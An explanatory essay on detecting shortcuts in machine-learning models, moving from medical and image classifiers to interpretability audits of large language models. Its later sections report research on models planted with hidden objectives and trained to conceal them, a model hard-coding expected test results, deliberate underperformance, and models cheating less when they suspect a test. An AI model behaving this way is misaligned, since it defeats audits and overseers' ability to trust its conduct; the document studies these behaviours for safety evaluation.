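In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the networks had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs to a probability.

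A program that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. In a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the team asked the doctors about the rule, and they thought it over and said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that kept their risk low.

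The model correctly predicted what happened to asthmatics under the usual care, so asthma is not a shortcut in the way a hospital tag is. The problem was using the model to decide who gets that care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Testing on held-back data could not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

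The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. It could have retrained them without the asthma feature, but nobody could tell what other such patterns they had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care that lowered their risk. The team chose logistic regression instead, where it could change the weight on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalized additive model that included terms for pairs of features, the same form as InterpretML's Explainable Boosting Machine. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. On held-out patients the model's AUROC was 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and so did the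 terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but recommended investigating before changing the terms.

Editing such a model is simple because its terms add up to a score that converts directly to a probability, and doctors can change one term without altering the others. If a patient's score is −2.0, including −0.5 from asthma, the predicted risk is $1/(1+e^{2.0})$, or 12%. Setting the asthma term to zero raises the score to −1.5 and the risk to 18%. If doctors instead redraw the term as +0.5, the score becomes −1.0 and the risk 27%.

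No data can confirm that 27% is right, because it would be unethical to leave asthmatics untreated to find out. The edited model would probably do slightly worse on the test set, where asthmatics had also received intensive care. A developer who accepted only changes that improve test accuracy would therefore reject the repair.

Another possible repair is to delete the asthma column and retrain the model, but Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature can change the curves of features correlated with it. The data also recorded wheezing, for example, so a retrained model might recover part of the asthma pattern from that. Editing the finished model leaves the other curves unchanged, although they may already contain some of the asthma effect.

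### The horse classifier and the source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network and an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier, using photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. This is a public collection of 9,963 images used to compare classifiers. Both models recognised horses in test images with excellent accuracy.

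The researchers computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through a model. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the heatmap for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

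Removing the tag and adding it both confirmed the finding. Cutting the tag out of horse images greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score but barely affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The pasting test is particularly convincing because damage to an image might lower the "horse" score but is unlikely to make the classifier label a car as a horse.

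Nobody can read heatmaps for thousands of images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to similar ones and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues, a list of numbers that this calculation produces. A large jump between neighbouring eigenvalues indicates clearly separate groups.

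A person then looks at a few examples from each group. For the horse images, SpRAy found four groups: a horse with a rider, a tag in an upright photograph, a tag in a wide photograph, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The researchers already knew about the tag from individual heatmaps, so this was a test of SpRAy on a known flaw.

SpRAy found a flaw in the neural network, which had looked sound. The software padded the edges of photographs to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to use this padding to recognise aeroplanes, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the flaw when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

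This is a rare example of a tool revealing a signal that nobody suspected. The tool probably worked because many heatmaps highlighted the same place. A shortcut that affects only a few images might not form a group, and a blur over the whole image might not stand out in any heatmap.

The same paper also shows how to follow a model's reliance during training. The researchers trained six neural networks to play the video game Breakout, saved 200 checkpoints of each, and computed heatmaps for the same recorded game scenes at every checkpoint. To compare objects of different sizes, they measured

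$$r = \frac{R_o / A_o}{R_f / A_f}$$

Here $R_o$ is the total heatmap score on the object and $A_o$ is the object's area, and $R_f$ and $A_f$ are the same figures for the whole frame. The ball became important first, then the paddle. The tunnels that good players dig through the sides of the wall became important after about 50 rounds of training. Plain gradient maps did not highlight the tunnels at any checkpoint, so a developer who used only gradients would have missed the change in strategy.

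### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many papers reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Radiologists look for signs of the disease in the lungs, and a sound model should do the same. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected that these networks did not (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; journal version 2021). A typical dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, gathered from publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources would separate the classes perfectly.

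Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that researchers trained networks in the same way as the published ones and audited hundreds of models to allow for random variation in training. The networks did well on held-back images from the original sources, but lost half of their performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler models showed the same gap, and it remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

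DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients to find out what the networks relied on. This method averages integrated gradients over many baselines, which in this case were X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, image corners, the diaphragm, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side.

The researchers then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The positive image's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63, and the negative image's rose by 13.85, which multiplies its odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's more. This control is worth copying because pasting almost anything into an X-ray can change a prediction. The swap shows how strongly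 a prediction can depend on the letters, but it involved only one pair of images, so it doesn't show how many predictions depend on them.

Testing in another hospital does not catch every shortcut. The networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex, and they could still do so in the new hospitals. If more men than women tested positive in both places, a network could use sex to improve its accuracy in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. The drop in accuracy in Spain supports this, but they did not measure how much of the remaining accuracy came from shortcuts.

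They recommended better data and more clinically useful labels, such as the severity of the disease. In an article by their department at the University of Washington (Allen School, 2021), DeGrave said that such models were probably rarely or never used clinically. At least one had apparently reached several hospitals, although its purpose there was unclear. His colleague Janizek added that a model can appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems only became clear across many images.

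### The latest repayment status

Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, trained a model on public credit card data to predict default. The model was a gradient boosting machine, a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. A lender would expect it to weigh a customer's latest repayment status alongside balances, amounts paid and earlier months. Global Shapley values, which summarise each feature's scores over the whole dataset, showed that it depended heavily on the latest status.

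Hall and colleagues followed this up with residuals, which measure how far predictions are from what happened. For a predicted default probability $p$ and an outcome $y$, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, the deviance residual is

$$r = \text{sign}(y - p)\sqrt{-2\,[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,]}$$

The residual is +2.1 if the model gives a punctual customer a 10% risk of default and she defaults, and −1.6 if it gives a late payer a 70% risk and he pays. Large residuals of both kinds were common, so the model often missed defaults by customers who had recently paid on time and payments by those who had recently been late. The researchers called the model "explainable, but probably not trustworthy".

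These residuals show that the model makes errors, but not that it relies too heavily on one feature. Suppose 70 of 100 late payers default and nothing else in the data distinguishes them. Then 70% is the right prediction for each, but the 30 who pay have large negative residuals. To show excessive reliance, a developer could compare the average prediction with the actual default rate within each repayment group. She could also train a second model with the feature removed or restricted and see whether it predicts any group better.

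Hall and colleagues use this example to argue that people can understand a model without having good reason to trust it. If the model does rely too much on repayment status, fixing it might require new data that distinguish, for example, a forgotten payment from serious financial trouble. A bank would also have to meet supervisory requirements before using such a model.

### Repairing the data

When a developer cannot edit a model directly, she can change its training data. In the horse classifier's data, she could crop out the tags, or paste them onto images of every class so that they no longer predict "horse". Removing a whole group is riskier because it leaves the model with no evidence about that group. If she dropped all patients with asthma from the pneumonia data, the hospital would need another way to decide on their care.

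Balancing the data requires examples that break the pattern, such as positive X-rays from the hospital that supplied the negative ones. The COVID-19 data had none, so someone would have to collect new images. Janizek explained in the Allen School article that the usual corrections fail when the disease and the data source match perfectly.

Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each learn to recognise one shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can tell a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones, the shortcut is present. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive images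 for DeGrave's Spanish data. DeGrave and colleagues combined those images with negatives from another collection, and networks trained on the combined data still performed poorly elsewhere. A clean result for one dataset may therefore not hold after a developer merges it with another. Each of the shortcut-detecting networks can also find only the shortcut it was trained on.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software for this kind of inspection and warns that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning.

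### Penalising unwanted attributions

A developer can also leave the data alone and change the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced this approach with the loss

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2 + \lambda_2\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The index $n$ runs over the examples, $k$ over the classes and $d$ over the features. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of that class. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In the middle term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The gradient $g_{nd}$ is the derivative of the sum of the log probabilities over all classes with respect to that feature, so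 the term grows when the model responds to small changes in a marked feature. The last term, known as weight decay, discourages large parameters $\theta$. The strengths of the last two terms are set by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

Developers normally choose such settings by measuring accuracy on held-back data, but this fails if the held-back data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments.

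They tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A model trained in the ordinary way reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and only 55% on the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level for digits without squares. In a simpler test with coloured pixels, marking about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset, was enough to make the model switch to another rule. When every batch of training data included marked examples, 50 were enough.

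Ross and colleagues also have a version for developers who do not know which features to mark. They train a model, mark the features it responds to most, train another model with those features penalised, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the resulting models. On the digits, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but by the last repetition the model was using the squares again in some cases.

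### When the penalty only cleans up the explanation

The penalty changes a gradient, and a model can have a small gradient for a feature that it still relies on. Suppose a scan classifier's score is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.5\,(3t^2 - 2t^3)$$

where $L$ is 1 if the scan shows a lesion, and $t$ is the darkness of a hospital tag, from 0 for no tag to 1 for a fully printed one. The gradient for the tag is $3t(1-t)$. Every training scan has either no tag or a fully printed one, and at both values the gradient is exactly zero. The penalty is therefore zero as well, and a gradient heatmap shows nothing on the tag. But removing the tag still lowers the score by 0.5.

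Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest gradient in a region around each training example:

$$L = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \varepsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|_2$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss, $\nabla_x f$ is the list of gradients for all features, and $m$ is a mask with a 1 for each irrelevant feature and a 0 for each relevant one. $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the change $\xi$, whose size is at most $\varepsilon$, affects only the irrelevant features. For a scan with a fully printed tag, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 allows changes that reach a tag darkness of 0.9, where the gradient is 0.27. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 allows changes that reach the steepest point, where the gradient is 0.75. The new penalty detects the reliance that the original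 one missed if $\varepsilon$ is large enough to reach the slope.

Computing this maximum exactly is impractical for real networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst, while Adv-R4 searches for a bad change step by step. Both can underestimate the maximum. Cert-R4 calculates an upper limit, which is never below the maximum but may be far above it.

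Their main measure was worst-group accuracy. The averages over several runs, in per cent, were:

| Training method | Digits with grey squares | Skin images with planted patches | Skin lesions with real patches | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Ross penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Ross penalty plus a limit on output changes | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
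| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

Cert-R4 did best on three of the four datasets, and Ghitu and colleagues report roughly a fifth fewer errors overall than with earlier methods. Some differences are unreliable. Rand-R4's result on plant leaves had a standard deviation of 29 points, and Cert-R4's lead of 0.6 points over the earlier combined method on real skin lesions is well within the variation between runs. On film reviews with a planted word at the start, worst-group accuracy was 0.1% after ordinary training, 64.7% with the Ross penalty and 83.0% with Adv-R4.

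### The skin-lesion case

A recent case involves a natural shortcut in a collection of skin-lesion images. A skin-cancer classifier should examine the lesion, but about half of the benign images also show a coloured patch on the skin, and earlier research had found that ordinary networks rely on these patches. Ghitu and colleagues marked the patches as irrelevant and retrained the classifier. With Rand-R4, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.7% to 78.2% and average accuracy rose from 82.0% to 87.3%.

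The test groups were benign lesions with a patch, benign lesions without one, and cancers. There was no group of cancers with a patch, which is the most dangerous combination for a model that treats patches as a sign that a lesion is benign. A developer could test this combination by pasting patches onto cancer images and counting how many predictions change to "benign".

The results also show why she should not judge the repair by the explanation alone. Ghitu and colleagues calculated how much the gradients inside the patches could vary. The figure was 0.0017 with the Ross penalty and 1.4 with Rand-R4, so by this measure the Ross penalty suppressed the patches far better. But its worst-group accuracy was 15 points lower than Rand-R4's, and its average accuracy was 9.5 points lower than that of ordinary training. The Ross penalty had made the network insensitive to the lesion as well as the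 patch.

A sound test is to change the marked feature and run the model on images where the shortcut and the label disagree. The developer can also compute attributions with a method not used in training. In the tag example, integrated gradients with a tagless baseline would attribute the full 0.5 to the tag. She should look at the whole image, because Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another.

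She also needs a comparison run without the attribution penalty. When Ghitu and colleagues reduced the number of masks but left weight decay unchanged, the accuracy of methods that used weight decay hardly changed. They suspect that weight decay produced much of the improvement that earlier papers credited to the penalties. The quality of the masks mattered more than their number, and masks that were too large did the most harm because they covered part of the real evidence.

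### Flaws that leave no report

These reports exist because someone found a flaw. A team that checks a faulty model, sees nothing wrong and deploys it has nothing to publish, and may never learn of its mistake. Ten published successes could come from a method that found 10 flaws out of 12 or 10 out of 1,000. Case reports therefore can't give a detection rate, whereas planted-flaw tests can, because the researchers know how many flaws they planted.

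Researchers found a few missed problems when they looked again. The original pneumonia project had overlooked chronic lung disease and chest pain, and a manual inspection of heatmaps had missed the aeroplane padding. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) asked what other bad patterns the rule-learning program might have missed, which cannot be determined from the published record.

The record probably also over-represents flaws that are easy to show, such as a tag in a corner or a single column in a table. Companies have little reason to publicise faults in their own products, whether or not they repaired them. They could still collect better evidence internally by keeping the charts from every check, including those that found nothing. If a fault appeared after deployment, they could then see whether the charts had shown it.

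## Audits of large language models before release

Developers of large language models publish some of their pre-release checks, including unflattering ones, in documents called system cards. Several cards from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, include analysis of what happens inside the model. The auditors look for unwanted behaviour, such as flattering users or faking the solution to a programming task, and for its cause. This search is broader than checking whether a classifier uses a hospital tag, and scoring the words of a prompt is poorly suited to it.

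### Why word scores say little about a long answer

Each token in a language model's answer has its own set of attribution scores, one for each token the model read before producing it. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 500, the first output token has 1,000 scores and the last has 1,499, because the model also reads what it has already written. The whole answer therefore has about 625,000 scores. A developer could add them up, but the total would give a comma as much weight as a word that determines the answer's conclusion.

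Many of the attribution scores would also go to earlier parts of the answer. If the third sentence recommends a product and the rest of the answer defends the recommendation, the attributions for the later sentences will tend to point to the third, which doesn't explain why the model recommended the product.

A more basic problem is that the cause of a behaviour may be in the model's parameters rather than in the text. If a model favours one country's interests in every policy discussion, no word in the prompt is responsible. Word scores remain useful for narrow questions about a single output token, such as which clause of a contract led the model to answer "yes".

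Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. It gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term project of fully decomposing neural networks to checks that are useful now. Those checks examine activations, the many intermediate numbers that each layer of a network computes for every token.

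### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The usual kind is linear:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total, $w \cdot h + b$, to a probability. To build a probe for harmful intent, a developer labels prompts as harmful or harmless, runs the model on them, records the activations, and fits $w$ and $b$. If a new prompt gives a total of 2, the probe gives an 88% probability of harmful intent.

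The developer has to know what she is looking for, because the labels define it. A high score also shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. The second scan classifier, for example, did not use a tag that was quite informative about its predictions.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

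$$h \approx \hat{h} = b + \sum_k a_k d_k$$

Each $d_k$ is a fixed direction, and $a_k$ is the amount of it in this activation. Training commonly minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k a_k$, with every $a_k \ge 0$. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the amounts to zero. Each direction is an internal feature, as opposed to the input features that an attribution scores. A person or another language model names each internal feature after reading the passages in which it is strongest. For Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds through the network. According to the outside summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the autoencoder's internal features had names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

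The names given to the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds are interpretations, and the directions themselves may be wrong. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data built from features they had chosen, so they knew which features should be recovered. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the directions correspond to real features.

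### From a hypothesis to an intervention

Anthropic's newer tool describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences instead of listing internal features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second rebuilds the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The researchers used the tool in checks on Claude Opus 4.6.

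1. **Hypothesis.** Earlier research had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 considers possible rhymes before it starts the second line of a couplet. The team suspected that Opus 4.6 does too. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model ended the second with "rabbit".
2. **Internal reading.** They read the description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. It already mentioned a rabbit.
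3. **Edit.** They changed the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and converted both versions back to activations.
4. **Intervention.** They added the difference between the two to the model's own activation at the line break and let the model continue.
5. **Comparison.** When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

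The fourth step corresponds to removing the tag from a scan. The step worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, so the activation at the line break is probably only part of the plan.

A couplet is a convenient test because anyone can see whether the rhyme changed. The same tool also helped to find a real fault in early checkpoints of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the user not being a native English speaker. In one conversation the word "vodka" seemed the obvious cause, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced it with "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions referred to the new language well before the model switched to it. This led the team to the training data, where they found prompts that had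 been translated into English paired with responses that had not. Finding those pairs is much better evidence than a plausible description, though the conclusive test would be to retrain the model without them.

Descriptions need this kind of support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that they can contain false details, such as a king's name when the text mentions only his dynasty, and put more trust in themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more troubling result from an experiment with a small open model. When training started from implausible descriptions, the finished tool rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

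### Four teams and a hidden objective

Researchers plant behaviours in language models, just as they plant tags in X-rays. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that score a language model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing anything about its training.

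Three teams found the objective, and all three could examine the model's weights and training data. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, questioned the model and searched the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Because the successful teams had access to both the weights and the data, the result can't show which mattered, though it is often taken as a success for interpretability. Searching the data by meaning was also a good baseline, and it didn't require looking inside the model.

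Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to auditing agents, language models that investigate on their own. Agents with access to the natural-language descriptions found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could find it without the training data. This suggests that reading activations can sometimes make up for missing training data, though the evidence comes from one model and the tool's own developers ran the test.

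### Internal tools against plain questioning

Testing on one planted objective gives little evidence about others, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours and replaced the human teams with an agent. One model defers to users who are wrong, another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and a third subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests.

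All 56 models started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess, giving $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each figure below comes from 896 runs, 16 per model.

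| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, from many generated openings | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message, in many generated chats | 53.2% |
| Auditor supplies the start of the answer, in many generated versions | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

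The three best tools all work without access to the model's internals. They were effective because a second language model wrote a large and varied set of prompts, and without it they did no better than ordinary chat.

Internal tools helped or hurt depending on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

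The internal tools did help in individual cases. One target was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws, and chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw internal features about regulation and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. Two of the generated-prompt tools exposed the scepticism in 15 runs. No internal tool exposed the bias towards Anthropic researchers. Asking the target to write the user's messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model, because the target wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic.

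Part of the trouble was that the agent did not follow up on the evidence it had. One target model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder surfaced an internal feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. The data scientists in Kaur's study similarly saw the spike at age 38 and did not pursue it.

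The comparison may also understate how useful internal tools are. The sparse autoencoder tool read activations from 50 general prompts, which might not reveal a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the output. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 auditing game in which questioning models without access to their internals was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests, so prompting does not always have the advantage.

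In other respects, the figures probably overstate how well every tool works. Ten guesses is generous, and training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. Every model tested had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure the rate of false alarms, and a developer who runs the same agent on a sound model will still receive ten guesses.

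Some of the planted behaviours may also be weak, and a tool's failure to find a behaviour that is barely present is little evidence against the tool. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B. The choice of control suggests that the 13 were the smaller Qwen versions that accompany the benchmark, so the problem may matter less for the main results.

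### The case against sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lost confidence in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The difficult part was detecting types of jailbreak (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that were not in the detector's training data. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the work, the team expected a probe built on a few readable internal features to be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than one built on the raw activations.

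Instead, probes on the raw activations did better and took few resources to build, so the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

A second study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but that simple methods gave similar results. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the findings are not fully independent.

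A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* replied that these results matter little to anyone who wants sparse autoencoders only to discover unlabelled features. The commenter also thought it unfair to use the same layer for every task, since a concept may be easy to read at one layer and not at another.

A probe can only confirm a suspicion, because an unsuspected fault has no labels to train on. But AuditBench tested its agent on discovering such faults, and sparse autoencoders added little there too. The case about AI regulation shows that they can lead an auditor to a question worth asking. A chart of internal features in which nothing looks alarming would be a very weak reason to deploy a model.

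### What the system cards report

The hypothesis that has received most attention in recent Claude system cards is that a model may suspect it is being tested and behave differently as a result. If so, its good behavior in an audit is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Reading the model's answers will not settle whether it suspects a test, because it may never mention the suspicion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken suspicion that it was being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 during its pre-release audit. Nobody can observe whether the model has this suspicion, so they checked whether their measure of it changed as expected. The measure detected suspicion more often in test conversations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. These results justify some confidence in the measure, but less in the exact percentages.

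In about 29% of audit conversations, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the outside summary *Section 4a*. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and studied whether its behaviour changed.

The newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with stricter and looser safeguards against misuse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the card's measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit conversation, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's suspicion that it is being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or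 more in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview seems to count any private suspicion, so it isn't comparable with these figures.

cheema's complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed behaviour, either in direction or in size. The omission matters a great deal to anyone relying on the audit. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. With suspicion in 43% of the conversations, the audit would report about 3.3%. In real use, where the model rarely suspected anything, the rate would be close to 5%. If suspicion made no difference, the audit would be accurate despite the 43%.

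A small outside experiment hints that a model may cheat less when it believes it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that tempts it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and telling a model that it is in a test is not the same as the model suspecting it. Still, the result is a reason to read the audit's good scores with caution. Suppressing Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would directly test whether the suspicion affects its behaviour.

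The 43% does not appear to have changed the decision to release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release on 9 November, and the company kept its rating of the risk from misalignment at "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with that rating, but he calls such ratings "a function of vibes" because Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement. According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of tests affects the company's confidence in the results.

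In September, Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Observed behavior seems to have counted for more than readings of model activations, which is reasonable while those readings are so hard to verify.

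### When the developer is also the assessor

In all of these cards, the company that wants to release the model also tests it, interprets the results and decides what to publish. Anthropic states that it ran most of the September evaluations in-house. Publishing the 43% counts in Anthropic's favour, because a developer gains little from a figure that weakens its own audit. But readers cannot tell which other analyses the company ran.

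Outside evaluators only partly reduce the problem. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests advanced models, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The assessment covered the model's abilities, so it does not confirm the internal analysis.

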